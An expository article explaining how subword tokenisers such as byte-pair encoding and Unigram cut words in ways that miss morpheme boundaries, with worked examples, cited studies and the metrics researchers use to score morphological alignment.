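# How subword tokenisation hides morphemes from language models

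## Morphemes, tokens and what a language model receives

A large language model is a program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Before the model receives any text, a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. This step is called subword tokenisation. The tokens come from a fixed list of strings, the model's vocabulary. Many are whole words and others are parts of words, and the usual methods put a string on the list because it is frequent. Linguists instead divide words into the parts that carry meaning, and the two divisions often disagree. *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *jogging*, which the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-3 cuts into *j* and *ogging*, neither of which has anything to do with running.

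### The parts of a word

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or has a grammatical function. The word *unlikeliest* contains four: *un-*, *like*, *-ly* and *-est*. The core, *like*, is the stem. The other three are affixes, a term that covers both prefixes such as *un-* and suffixes such as *-ly*.

Affixes serve two purposes. Derivation makes a new word: *-ly* turns *like* into *likely*, and *un-* turns *likely* into its opposite. Inflection changes only a word's grammatical form, so *-est* makes the superlative of *unlikely* and *-ed* makes the past tense of *walk*. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat the two as ends of a continuum. Inflectional affixes tend to have predictable meanings, and grammar often requires them. Derivational affixes attach to a narrower range of words, and the meaning of the result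 can be hard to guess from the parts. For example, *realise* usually means "notice", which a reader would not infer from *real*.

Spelling can change where morphemes join. The *-ly* of *unlikely* becomes *-li-* in *unlikeliest*, and when Batsuren and colleagues split *copywriters* into *copy*, *write*, *-er* and *-s*, the parts contain one more *e* than the word does. A tokeniser only cuts strings, so it cannot recover *angry* from *angrily*.

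English words have fairly few morphemes, about 1.7 on average, compared with 1.1 for Vietnamese and 3.7 for Greenlandic, according to an early count by the linguist Joseph Greenberg that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, build long words by adding a series of affixes with fairly clear boundaries between them. The Turkish *evlerimizde*, "in our houses", consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-de* (in). In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) collected Turkish words with as many as seven affixes from student essays. In other languages, one ending marks several grammatical features at once. The Russian *-om* in *stolom*, a form of the word for table, marks the instrumental case, the singular and the noun's declension.

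Arabic is harder still for any method that cuts words into consecutive pieces. It fits a root, usually three consonants, into a pattern of vowels and other consonants. The root *k-t-b*, which concerns writing, gives *kitāb* (book) and *kātib* (writer). Arabic spells the long *ā* with a letter, which in both words falls between root consonants, so no single cut can separate root from pattern. For this reason, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues chose Arabic in *Morphemes without Borders* to examine whether models capture word structure or rely on memorised forms.

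Chinese raises a different difficulty, because a character generally stands for one whole morpheme. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. The character for tea, 茶, has the grass radical at the top, and the characters for push (推) and pull (拉) share the hand radical on the left. A radical is part of a morpheme's written form and not itself a morpheme, but it resembles a stem or an affix in that many characters share it and, as Haslett (2025) notes in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, it often conveys useful information. Many tokenisers can cut inside a character because they work on bytes, the units in which computers store text.

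### From a word to a vector

A vocabulary of whole words would avoid bad cuts, but no such list is ever complete. Jurafsky and Martin give a rule of thumb, known as Herdan's or Heaps' law, that a text of *N* running words has roughly *kN*<sup>β</sup> distinct words, where *k* is a constant and β often lies between 0.44 and 0.56. The number of distinct words grows about as fast as the square root of the text's length, without levelling off. Shakespeare's works have 884,000 running words and 31,000 distinct ones, while COCA, a corpus of American English, has 440 million and two million.

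A vocabulary of morphemes would be much smaller, but Jurafsky and Martin consider morphemes too hard to define, and in some languages too hard to separate, to serve as a standard unit for all languages. Developers settled on subwords, which can be any string. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, builds them by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. Its great advantage is that the tokeniser can represent any word. If *lower* never occurred in the training text, the tokeniser can still split it into *low* and *er*, or in the worst case into single letters. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers who use these models, most entries in a finished vocabulary are complete words and about 30 to 40 per cent are parts of words.

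OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) records that *induction* is one of them, number 14355. This number is only a position in a list, so it doesn't show that the word ends in *-ion* or is related to *induce*.

The model next uses the number to fetch the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that it can calculate with. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the mechanism as a lookup table *E* with *V* rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and *d* columns. One can write token 14355 as a row *x* of *V* entries, all zero except for a 1 in position 14355. The product *xE* is then row 14355 of the table. In practice the program skips the multiplication and reads the row directly.

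These tables are large. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 128,000 tokens with 8,192 numbers each, and Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens with 5,376 each, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026). Each table therefore holds more than a billion numbers. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the model, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The model can then treat *cat* and *dog* as related even though their positions in the vocabulary are arbitrary.

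From here on the model works with vectors. Each layer in turn updates every vector based on the tokens around it, so the vector for *bank* after *river* differs from the one for *bank* after *money*. At the end, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its output is therefore also made of tokens, and it has to spell a new word as a sequence of existing ones.

The model never receives the letters inside a token. Barolo uses this to explain why, until recently, chatbots confidently miscounted the *r*'s in *strawberry*. Models do pick up some spelling indirectly, however. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small classifier to judge from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. On cases balanced so that guessing would score 50 per cent, the classifier reached 84.0 per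 cent with embeddings from the open model GPT-J, 75.5 with GPT-2 and 67.1 with BERT, a Google model from 2018.

Part of this knowledge comes from the way related words share both letters and meaning. When Sato and Sasano trained a small model on text in which a fixed random string replaced each token, the classifier's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 53.8 per cent. On the ordinary text, accuracy was 80.4 per cent for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3 per cent for tokens of seven or more, which are the most likely to contain several morphemes.

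A model has to infer what is inside a token, and it can learn that a letter occurs somewhere in a token without learning how the token is spelled. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models can spell out single tokens on request, but that a simple linear classifier could not extract the letters from the embeddings.

### Why rare and new words matter most

The way a tokeniser splits a common word may hardly matter, because a model that has seen *induction* thousands of times has had many chances to learn what it means. The split is more likely to matter for rare words, and roughly half of the distinct words in a large collection of text occur only once.

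Most people understand *misgovern* the first time they read it, because they know *govern* and they know *mis-* from *misjudge* and *mislead*. If a tokeniser splits the word into *mis* and *govern*, the model can use an embedding of *govern* learned from every passage about governing, and an embedding of *mis* learned from other words with the same prefix. If the split comes one letter later, giving *misg* and *overn*, neither token appeared in the model's training texts about government, and the input no longer shows the link to *govern*. The model may still work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence or from earlier examples of the same two tokens, but a rare word provides few such examples.

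Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, put this into a more exact form, which they borrowed from psychology. On their account a model can get at the meaning of a complex word by two routes. Either it has stored the meaning, or it must compute the meaning from the pieces. Their examples come from BERT:

| Word | BERT's tokens | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Route to the meaning |
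|---|---|---|---|
| *stabilize* | *stabilize* | not given | stored in the word's own vector |
| *finalize* | *final*, *ize* | 2,540 | stored elsewhere in the model |
| *mobilize* | *mob*, *ili*, *ze* | 6,904 | stored elsewhere in the model |
| *tribalize* | *tribal*, *ize* | 0 | computed from the tokens |
| *templatize* | *te*, *mp*, *lat*, *ize* | 0 | computed from the tokens |

BERT's training text came mainly from Wikipedia, so BERT had ample opportunity to learn *mobilize* as a unit despite its senseless tokens, but no such opportunity with *templatize*. Hofmann and colleagues therefore expected bad cuts to do much less damage in words like *mobilize* than in words like *templatize*. They regard the difference between storing a word's meaning and computing it from its parts as a matter of degree. They also accept a token with more than one morpheme, such as *tribal* (*tribe* and *-al*),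 if its edges fall on morpheme boundaries.

### The wug test

A test of whether a speaker or a model can compute the form of a word has to rule out memorisation. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psycholinguist Jean Berko (later Jean Berko Gleason) did this with nonce words, which are words invented for the occasion. She reasoned that a child who gives *witches* as the plural of *witch* may only be repeating a known word, but a child who gives *gutches* as the plural of the invented noun *gutch* must have a rule.

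The experiment used 27 picture cards. One showed a bird-like animal, and the experimenter told the child it was a wug. The experimenter then showed a picture of two of them and began a sentence, stopping just before the plural. Other cards tested past tenses, possessives and other forms. Berko tested preschool children aged four and five and 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven. She used the answers of twelve college graduates as the standard.

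Seventy-six per cent of the preschoolers and 97 per cent of the first-graders said *wugs*. Other endings were harder. Across both groups, 91 per cent of the children could supply *glasses*, but only 36 per cent could make *tasses* from the invented word *tass*, which has the same ending as *glass*. If the test had used only real words, most of these children would have seemed to know a rule that they did not yet have.

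The children did much worse on derivation than on inflection. When asked what to call a man whose job is to *zib*, every adult said *zibber*, but only 11 per cent of the children did. Half the adults called a very tiny wug a *wuglet*, but no child used a suffix to name it. Berko had expected some difficulty with derivation because young children know few words that share a derivational suffix.

Researchers now give versions of this test to language models, whose training text contains nearly all ordinary words in nearly all their forms. Ismayilzada and colleagues replaced each real root in their Turkish and Finnish material with an invented one that fits the sound patterns of the language. Because a model has no picture, the researchers defined each invented root by giving the original. They then gave the model a list of affixes and asked it to build the word.

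In the wug test, a child hears *wug* as one word, while a model receives the tokens that the tokeniser produces from its spelling. If a model fails, it may lack the rule being tested, or it may have the rule but be unable to apply it to an unfamiliar sequence of tokens.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of tokenisation and morphemes easily run together three questions that need different evidence.

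One question is whether token edges miss morpheme boundaries. This concerns only the tokeniser, so a researcher can answer it without running a language model, by comparing the tokens with a reference list of words that linguists have divided into morphemes. Batsuren and colleagues call this intrinsic evaluation.

Another question is whether the misses cause errors. Answering it requires testing a model on a task, which Batsuren and colleagues call extrinsic evaluation. They point out that a model can still succeed on a badly cut word if the other tokens in the sentence make the meaning clear. Badly cut words are also often rare, and a model may do poorly on them because of their rarity and not the cuts, so a fair comparison has to hold frequency constant.

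The last question is whether better boundaries make better models. A boundary that causes errors in an existing model might be easy to fix, or the fix might have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Testing this usually means retraining models with a different tokeniser, which also changes how many tokens a text takes up and how often each token appears in training. Either of these changes can raise or lower the results on its own.

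## How byte-pair encoding chooses its units

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a file compression algorithm, published by Philip Gage in 1994. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file, replaces every occurrence with a single byte the file does not use, and repeats. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into parts. Translation systems at the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle words outside them. Among 100 rare words from their German training text, the researchers found 56 compounds and five words made of a stem and a transparent affix, all of which a translator could work out from the parts.

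So the method had a linguistic motive. The researchers also tried Morfessor, a program that searches a text for morpheme-like units. Their German text had 100 million running words, 1.75 million of them distinct. Morfessor reduced these to 544,000 distinct units, still far too many for a translation system, and left 237 items in a test text unknown. BPE needed only 63,000 distinct units and left nothing in the test text unknown. It split the German text into 112 million units, compared with 550 million for single characters.

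### The algorithm

BPE first learns a list of merges from a training text and then applies the list to any other text.

1. Split every word of the training text into characters and add a symbol that marks the end of the word. (Many later tokenisers mark the start of a word instead.)
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring units, ignoring pairs that straddle two words. A word that occurs 500 times adds 500 to the count of each of its pairs.
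3. Join the most frequent pair wherever it occurs. The joined string becomes a new token.
4. Recount the pairs and join again, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.
5. To cut a new text, split it into characters and replay the merges in the order in which the algorithm learned them.

The number of merges is the only setting. Many current tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, because there are only 256 possible bytes and together they can represent any text. Shao (2026), in *Pruned BPE*, writes the choice of the next pair as

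(*a*, *b*) = arg max *f*(*x*, *y*)

where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the number of times that unit *y* directly follows unit *x* in the training text as currently cut. The expression "arg max" picks out the pair with the highest count. The formula has no term for meaning. It also has no term for the number of different words that contain the pair, so a pair from one very common word can beat a pair from many rarer words.

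The finished vocabulary contains the 256 bytes, the merged strings and any reserved tokens. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, for example, consist of 256 bytes, 50,000 merged strings and one reserved token that marks the end of a text.

Some widely used tokenisers depart slightly from step 5. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiteToken* that tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenisation library, stores each merged string but not the two parts that produced it. If the algorithm learned *abcd* by joining *ab* and *cd*, a strict replay allows only that join, while tiktoken will also join *a* and *bcd*. Both versions only join units and never split them.

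### Four French verbs

The present-tense "we" form of most French verbs ends in *-ons*. Suppose a training text contains only *montrons* ("we show") five times, *entrons* ("we enter") four times, *portons* ("we carry") three times and *mourons* ("we die") twice. The stems are *montr-*, *entr-*, *port-* and *mour-*. For simplicity, the counts below leave out the end-of-word symbol.

| Merge | Count | *montrons* (5) | *entrons* (4) | *portons* (3) | *mourons* (2) |
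|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | m o n t r o n s | e n t r o n s | p o r t o n s | m o u r o n s |
| o + n | 19 | m on t r on s | e n t r on s | p o r t on s | m o u r on s |
| on + s | 14 | m on t r ons | e n t r ons | p o r t ons | m o u r ons |
| r + ons | 11 | m on t rons | e n t rons | p o r t ons | m o u rons |
| t + rons | 9 | m on trons | e n trons | p o r t ons | m o u rons |

The pair *o* and *n* is initially the most frequent, occurring 14 times in the suffix and five times in the stem of *montrons*. After the second merge, all four words end in the token *ons*, which is what a linguist would want, at least for the suffix.

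The third merge undoes this. Three of the four stems end in *r*, so the pair *r* and *ons* occurs 11 times, more than any other. The algorithm joins them, and *entrons* now ends in *rons* while *portons* still ends in *ons*. After the fourth merge, the suffix appears in three different tokens, *ons*, *rons* and *trons*. A model receives these as three unrelated numbers and has to learn separately that each can mark a "we" form. The example is small, but *rons* is also a token in GPT-4's vocabulary.

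Byte-pair encoding applies the same merges to words that were not in the training text. *Tenons* ("we hold") becomes *t*, *e*, *n* and *ons*, but *serons* ("we will be") becomes *s*, *e* and *rons*. Whether the suffix *-ons* stands alone in a new word therefore depends on the letter before it.

Stopping after two merges would have kept the suffix as a separate unit here, but in practice a developer sets one size for the whole vocabulary. After forming *-ons*, the algorithm still has thousands of merges to make for other words, and it will join *r* and *ons* as soon as that pair is the most frequent.

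### Where the cuts go wrong

Joining the end of a stem to a suffix, as in *rons*, is only one way BPE loses a morpheme. In a more complicated case from the German output of Sennrich and colleagues, their system split the *forschungsinstituten* part of a word for health research institutes into *forsch*, *ungsinstitu* and *ten*. The middle token contains the suffix *-ung*, a linking *s* and most of *Institut*, whose final *t* is joined to the plural ending in the last token. The system still translated the word correctly, so a bad cut need not cause an error.

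Frequent words lose their internal boundaries because the merges continue until each word is a single token. In the French example, two more merges turn *montrons* into one token. English *government* and *governor* are both common, and once each has its own token, nothing in the input shows that they share *govern*. Bostrom and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, compared a BPE tokeniser with a database of English morphemes and found that it cut at only 12.9 per cent of the morpheme boundaries, counting each word as often as it occurs in English Wikipedia. They attribute this partly to common derived words that the tokeniser keeps whole.

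Byte-pair encoding seldom builds a rare stem, because the stem's letter pairs don't occur often enough to reach the top of the count. When the tokeniser replays its merges on a word with that stem, it splits the stem into strings that it learned from other words. Bostrom and Durrett's tokeniser, for example, cut *nanotechnology* into *n*, *an*, *ote*, *chn* and *ology*.

The last problem is that BPE is greedy. It merges the best pair at each step and never undoes a merge. The same tokeniser cut *tricycles* into *t*, *ric*, *y* and *cles*. The boundary between *tri-* and *cycle* lies inside *ric*. Once the tokeniser has joined those three letters, no later merge can separate them, even if the vocabulary contains both *tri* and *cycle*.

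### Why common affixes become tokens anyway

BPE finds many affixes. A suffix such as *-ing* follows thousands of different verbs, and each adds to the counts of *i* + *n* and *n* + *g*, while a stem collects counts only from its own few forms. BPE therefore merges the affix early, just as it made *ons* a token before any of the French stems.

In *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets*, Chelombitko, Hämäläinen and Komissarov (2026) trained BPE tokenisers with small vocabularies of 4,096 tokens on Wikipedia word lists. They compared the cuts with known boundaries between stems and derivational affixes in 15 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and misplaced cuts, BPE scored 0.34 on average and random cuts scored 0.15. BPE did much better than chance but still got most boundaries wrong. The comparison left out inflection,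 which includes some of the most frequent suffixes.

An affix becomes a token because it is frequent, but that frequency also tends to hide it inside longer tokens. If *ing* is very common, then *t* + *ing* and *r* + *ing* are common too, so they become strong candidates for the next merges. Bostrom and Durrett found the usual English affixes in their BPE vocabulary, but the tokeniser almost always merged them into longer tokens when it split actual text. An affix stays a separate token mainly in words too rare to have their own token, and only if no merge has joined it to the letters before it.

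### Leftover tokens

Every merge adds a token to the vocabulary, including merges that are only a step towards a longer string. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this with *safeguar*, which their algorithm built on the way to *safeguard*. After the next merge, *safeguar* no longer occurred on its own in the training text. Shao gives *vironment* and *ournal* as further examples.

Sun and colleagues developed a way to find such leftovers in existing tokenisers. For each token they count *F*₁, the number of times that it appears in the finished cut of a large text, and *F*₂, the number of times that it disappears into a longer token. The ratio

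*R* = *F*₁ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

is low for a token that almost always merges further. But it is also low for useful strings such as *re* and *ing*, so Sun and colleagues added a condition about neighbours. *Includ* is followed by little else than *e*, *ed*, *es* or *ing*, whereas *re* can precede a great many things. They classed a token as a leftover only if its ratio was low and the tokens on at least one side of it varied little.

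They applied this test to the English-letter tokens of six tokenisers, using a large collection of English web text. The share of leftovers ranged from 4.1 per cent in BLOOM, a multilingual open model, to 10.4 per cent in Google's Gemma 3. It was 5.1 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen models and 8.0 per cent in the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. These figures depend on the thresholds chosen. Without the condition about neighbours, the range is 6.0 to 15.6 per cent.

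Qwen's vocabulary contains *includ*, the stem of *including* as spelled. But *including* has its own token, so the tokeniser almost never uses the stem in words that contain it. A morpheme's presence in the vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the model will ever receive it as a unit.

Leftovers appear when a word is rare or misspelled, and a model has had little training on them. Qwen's tokeniser cuts *corruptions* into *cor* and *ruptions*. Sun and colleagues removed the leftovers from the vocabulary, split any that occurred into smaller tokens, and merged these again using only the remaining tokens, which gave *corruption* and *s*. Similarly, *democr* and *atically* became *democratic* and *ally*. They did this without retraining the models. When they added errors to the questions in a test, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points with the original tokeniser and by 0.82 with the reduced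 one. On six ordinary benchmarks, the reduced tokeniser lowered the model's scores by at most half a point.

Leftovers are rare by definition, so they take up little room in a text. When Shao hid them from the model and gave their places in the vocabulary to more useful strings, the text became only 0.27 to 0.36 per cent shorter.

### The Unigram alternative

BPE builds a vocabulary from the bottom up. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed the Unigram tokeniser, which starts with a very large set of candidate strings and removes those that it can best do without. It gives each string *x* in the vocabulary a probability *p*(*x*) and treats the tokens of a text as independent, so the probability of one particular way of cutting a text into *M* tokens is

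*P*(**x**) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*<sub>*M*</sub>)

The tokeniser uses the cut with the highest probability. Training looks for the vocabulary and the probabilities that make the whole training text as probable as possible. Because a sentence *X*<sub>*s*</sub> allows many cuts, its probability is the sum over all of them, and the quantity to maximise is

*L* = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> log Σ<sub>**x** ∈ *S*(*X*<sub>*s*</sub>)</sub> *P*(**x**)

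where *S*(*X*<sub>*s*</sub>) is the set of possible cuts of the sentence. No known method finds the best vocabulary directly. Kudo's procedure therefore alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probabilities for the current vocabulary. Then it works out how much *L* would fall without each string and discards the fifth of the strings that matter least. Single characters always stay. In the usual software, as *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (2025) describes, the estimate of the loss comes from replacing each string with the next-best way of cutting it.

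In information theory, the ideal code for a string of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, so the most probable cut under the formula is the one with the shortest total code. In an invented example, *ons* takes 6 bits, *rons* 10, *ent* 9 and *entr* 12. Cutting *entrons* into *entr* and *ons* takes 18 bits, while *ent* and *rons* take 19, so the tokeniser chooses the cut at the morpheme boundary. If a single *r* takes 5 bits, *r* and *ons* together take 11, only one more than *rons*. Dropping *rons* from the vocabulary would lengthen the code only slightly, so it is a likely candidate for removal.

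Frequency has opposite effects in the two methods. In BPE, a common suffix produces common pairs, so the algorithm merges the suffix into its neighbours. Unigram gives a common suffix a high probability, which favours splits that keep it separate. Unigram also compares complete splits of a word, so an early decision cannot rule out a better split.

Bostrom and Durrett trained a BPE tokeniser and a Unigram tokeniser on the same text, each with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. BPE split *corrupted* into *cor* and *rupted*, while Unigram split it into *corrupt* and *ed*. Unigram also split *tricycles* into *tri*, *cycle* and *s*, and *nanotechnology* into *nano* and *technology*. In English words with several morphemes, 38.6 per cent of BPE's cuts fell on a morpheme boundary, compared with 62.2 per cent of Unigram's. Unigram still found only 20.1 per cent of all the boundaries, because it too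 keeps common words whole. If *entrons* had its own token at 17 bits, Unigram would choose that token over both of the cuts above.

Land (2026) found a similar result in *MinGram*, which trained tokenisers with about 33,000 tokens and scored how well the tokens matched word structure in English, German and Finnish. Unigram averaged 1.50 and BPE 0.71 on an index where higher is better. Two methods that aim only for the smallest number of tokens scored lower, at 0.58 and 0.54, so optimising only for compression seems to produce tokens that match morphemes less well. Unigram did not do better on every word. It cut *coloured* into *colour* and *ed*, where BPE gave *col* and *oured*, but BPE cut *outspoken* correctly into *out* and *spoken*, where Unigram gave *outs*, *po* and *ken*. Unigram has no more information about meaning than BPE has, and its better cuts are a side effect of its statistics.

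Land also trained 20 small English language models with each tokeniser. Those with Unigram needed 0.7127 bits to predict each byte of new text, compared with 0.7138 for those with BPE. The difference was consistent but only about 0.15 per cent. BPE remains the usual choice, which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes to fast, widely available software and the influence of early open models that used it. Some newer methods keep BPE but forbid merges across morpheme boundaries.

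### What a larger vocabulary changes

Developers have tended to enlarge their vocabularies. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) notes that cutting off a BPE vocabulary of 200,000 tokens after a smaller number of merges gives the same tokeniser as training the smaller one. A larger BPE vocabulary therefore makes all the joins of the smaller one, including any that cross morpheme boundaries, and then adds more.

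Enlarging a byte-pair vocabulary adds tokens without removing any, so more morphemes can get a token of their own. But the extra merges only remove cuts within words, so the tokeniser can never mark a morpheme boundary that it missed with the smaller vocabulary. A larger vocabulary will therefore score better in a study that counts morphemes in the vocabulary, but not in one that counts the morpheme boundaries found in words.

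Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2025), in *SampoNLP*, trained BPE tokenisers with 8,000 to 256,000 tokens on Wikipedia in Hungarian, Finnish and Estonian, three related agglutinative languages, and counted how many reference morphemes had their own token. In Hungarian, the share rose from 25.2 per cent with 8,000 tokens to 78.4 per cent with 240,000. Over the full range, it rose only from 7.9 to 23.7 per cent in Finnish and from 11.3 to 26.8 per cent in Estonian. The researchers link the low figures to sound changes that give one Finnish or Estonian stem several spellings. Gains slowed as the vocabularies grew, and the researchers recommend 80,000 to 128,000 tokens for Hungarian and Estonian and up to 150,000 for Finnish. They extracted the reference morphemes automatically by filtering the stems and affixes in spell-checking dictionaries, and they do not claim that every item is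 a true morpheme. Another weakness of the measure is that a string can be in the vocabulary, as *includ* is, without appearing as a token in the words where it belongs.

In *QuechuaTok*, Contreras (2026) trained tokenisers on 200,000 sentences of Southern Quechua, an Andean language that is also agglutinative. Contreras measured fertility (the average number of tokens per word) and the share of morpheme boundaries where the tokeniser made a cut.

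| Vocabulary | BPE: tokens per word | BPE: boundaries found | Unigram: tokens per word | Unigram: boundaries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.233 | 6.67% | 2.318 | 66.67% |
| 8,000 | 1.918 | 6.67% | 1.953 | 26.67% |
| 16,000 | 1.636 | 6.67% | 1.638 | 33.33% |

With larger vocabularies, BPE encoded the text more compactly, but its token boundaries did not improve. Contreras concludes that BPE was storing long strings whole instead of learning word structure. For example, *kunapiqa* became one token although it contains three suffixes, which mark the plural, the location and the topic of the sentence.

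The boundary figures come from only 15 test words. The percentages are consistent with 30 boundaries, of which BPE found two. It made two correct cuts in *wasiykikunapiqa*, which it divided into *wasi*, *yki* and *kunapiqa*. One more correct cut would have raised its score by half. The sample is enough to show that BPE did badly on Quechua but too small to show how badly, and the drop and partial recovery in the Unigram figures may be noise. The measure also does not penalise extra cuts, so a tokeniser that split every word into letters would score 100 per cent.

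Contreras's larger test compared BPE with PRPE, a tokeniser that uses a handwritten list of 23 Quechua suffixes and found 83.33 per cent of the morpheme boundaries. Two small models, identical except for the Quechua tokeniser, learned to translate from Spanish into Quechua. On 12,206 test sentences, the PRPE model scored 7.05 and the BPE model 4.18 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The PRPE model did better even though its sentences were longer, averaging 18.6 tokens against 11.4. Both scores are very low, and the PRPE vocabulary was larger, with 22,000 entries against 16,000, so the morpheme boundaries may not account for the whole difference.

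Evidence on vocabulary size from larger models is mixed. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens steadily lowered the number of tokens per Arabic word but did not consistently raise a model's accuracy on Arabic tests. Arcee found consistent gains in small-scale training with 200,000 tokens, most clearly in French and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It also tried SuperBPE, a variant that allows merges across the spaces between words. This shortened English text by about 29 per cent but did not measurably improve the model, so Arcee kept ordinary BPE.

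## Measuring how well tokens match morphemes

Contreras's Quechua figures give the share of morpheme boundaries that a tokeniser found but leave out cuts in the wrong place. Researchers therefore usually report two scores, the share of boundaries found and the share of cuts that are correct. Both require a gold standard, which is a reference list of correctly divided words.

### Precision, recall and F1

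Let *T* be the set of places where a tokeniser cuts a word, and *G* the set of places where the gold standard has a morpheme boundary. The start and end of the word do not count. If |*T* ∩ *G*| is the number of cuts that fall on a boundary, then

precision = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*|

recall = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the tokeniser's cuts that fall on morpheme boundaries, and recall is the share of morpheme boundaries that the tokeniser cuts at. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one.

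The first two rows of the table show scores for *entrons* and *portons* as BPE split them after three merges in the French example. Each word has one gold boundary, before *-ons*.

| Tokens | Cuts | Correct cuts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e n t rons | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p o r t ons | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| p o r t o n s | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| port ons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

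Splitting a word into single letters always gives a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of gaps between letters that are morpheme boundaries. This precision is a useful baseline. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a baseline of 0.13 to 0.20 for Hindi and Marathi. The tokenisers of GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 had precision at or near this baseline, so their high recall came only from cutting words into many pieces. Tokenisers from Sarvam, an Indian developer, placed 29 to 34 per cent of their cuts on morpheme boundaries, about twice the baseline. No tokeniser had an F1 above 0.48.

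A poor vocabulary can even produce perfect recall. According to *LangMAP* (2026), the Qwen2.5 vocabulary has only 67 entries in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Any tokeniser limited to those entries has to cut Hindi almost character by character, so its recall is 1.

Precision also depends on how we combine results across words. *Entrons* and *portons* together have seven cuts, one of them correct, so pooling the cuts gives a precision of 1/7. Averaging the two words' precisions gives 1/8. Pooling, or micro-averaging, gives more weight to words with many cuts.

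A stricter method counts whole morphemes instead of boundaries. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) gives the example of *books* cut into *boo*, *k* and *s*. One of the two cuts is correct, so boundary precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. But only *s* matches a morpheme exactly, so morpheme precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2.

### MorphScore

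MorphScore is the most widely used test of this kind across languages. Arnett and Bergen (2024) introduced it in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, with word lists for 22 languages. Each word has one marked morpheme boundary, and the word scores 1 if the tokeniser cuts there, regardless of any other cuts, and 0 otherwise. For example, the Basque word *aldiz* consists of *aldi* and *-z*, so it scores 1 if split as *aldi* + *z* and 0 if split as *al* + *diz*. MorphScore is the average over all the words.

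This is recall for a single boundary per word, so it does not penalise extra boundaries. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, point out that *gathered* split into eight letters scores a perfect 1, although its F1 is 0.25. Using a single boundary also causes trouble in agglutinative languages. The Turkish *arabaları* consists of *araba* (car), the plural *-lar* and the case ending *-ı*. Splitting it into *araba* and *ları* scores 1, while splitting it into *arabalar* and *ı* scores 0, though each split finds one of the two boundaries.

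Poelman and colleagues then tested Unigram tokenisers on all the morpheme boundaries in 13 languages. In words with at least three morphemes, the tokenisers missed a larger share of the boundaries between suffixes than of those between stem and suffix in every language except French, Spanish and Czech. In Finnish, they found 37.2 per cent of the boundaries between stem and suffix and 19.9 per cent of those between suffixes. The researchers suspect that errors among suffixes do more harm, because a two-letter suffix loses half its length when one letter ends up in the next token. They did not test this on a model.

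The 2025 version of MorphScore covers 70 languages and reports precision as well as recall. It allows a prefix, a stem and a suffix, but still treats a chain of suffixes as one unit. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026) also notes this limitation for languages such as Turkish.

### Words left whole

If a tokeniser keeps a common word such as *months* whole, recall for that word is 0 and precision is undefined (0/0), so researchers have to decide how to handle such words.

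- **Count them as errors.** Bostrom and Durrett did this in their comparison of BPE and Unigram. The score then shows how often the model's input marks a boundary, but it falls as the vocabulary grows.
- **Count them as correct.** A model has seen *months* often enough to learn its meaning without a cut. But a tokeniser can then get a high score simply by storing many words.
- **Drop them.** The score then describes only the words that the tokeniser splits. Arnett and Bergen made this choice, though it may put a tokeniser that makes few cuts at a disadvantage, because the words that remain are the ones it handles worst.

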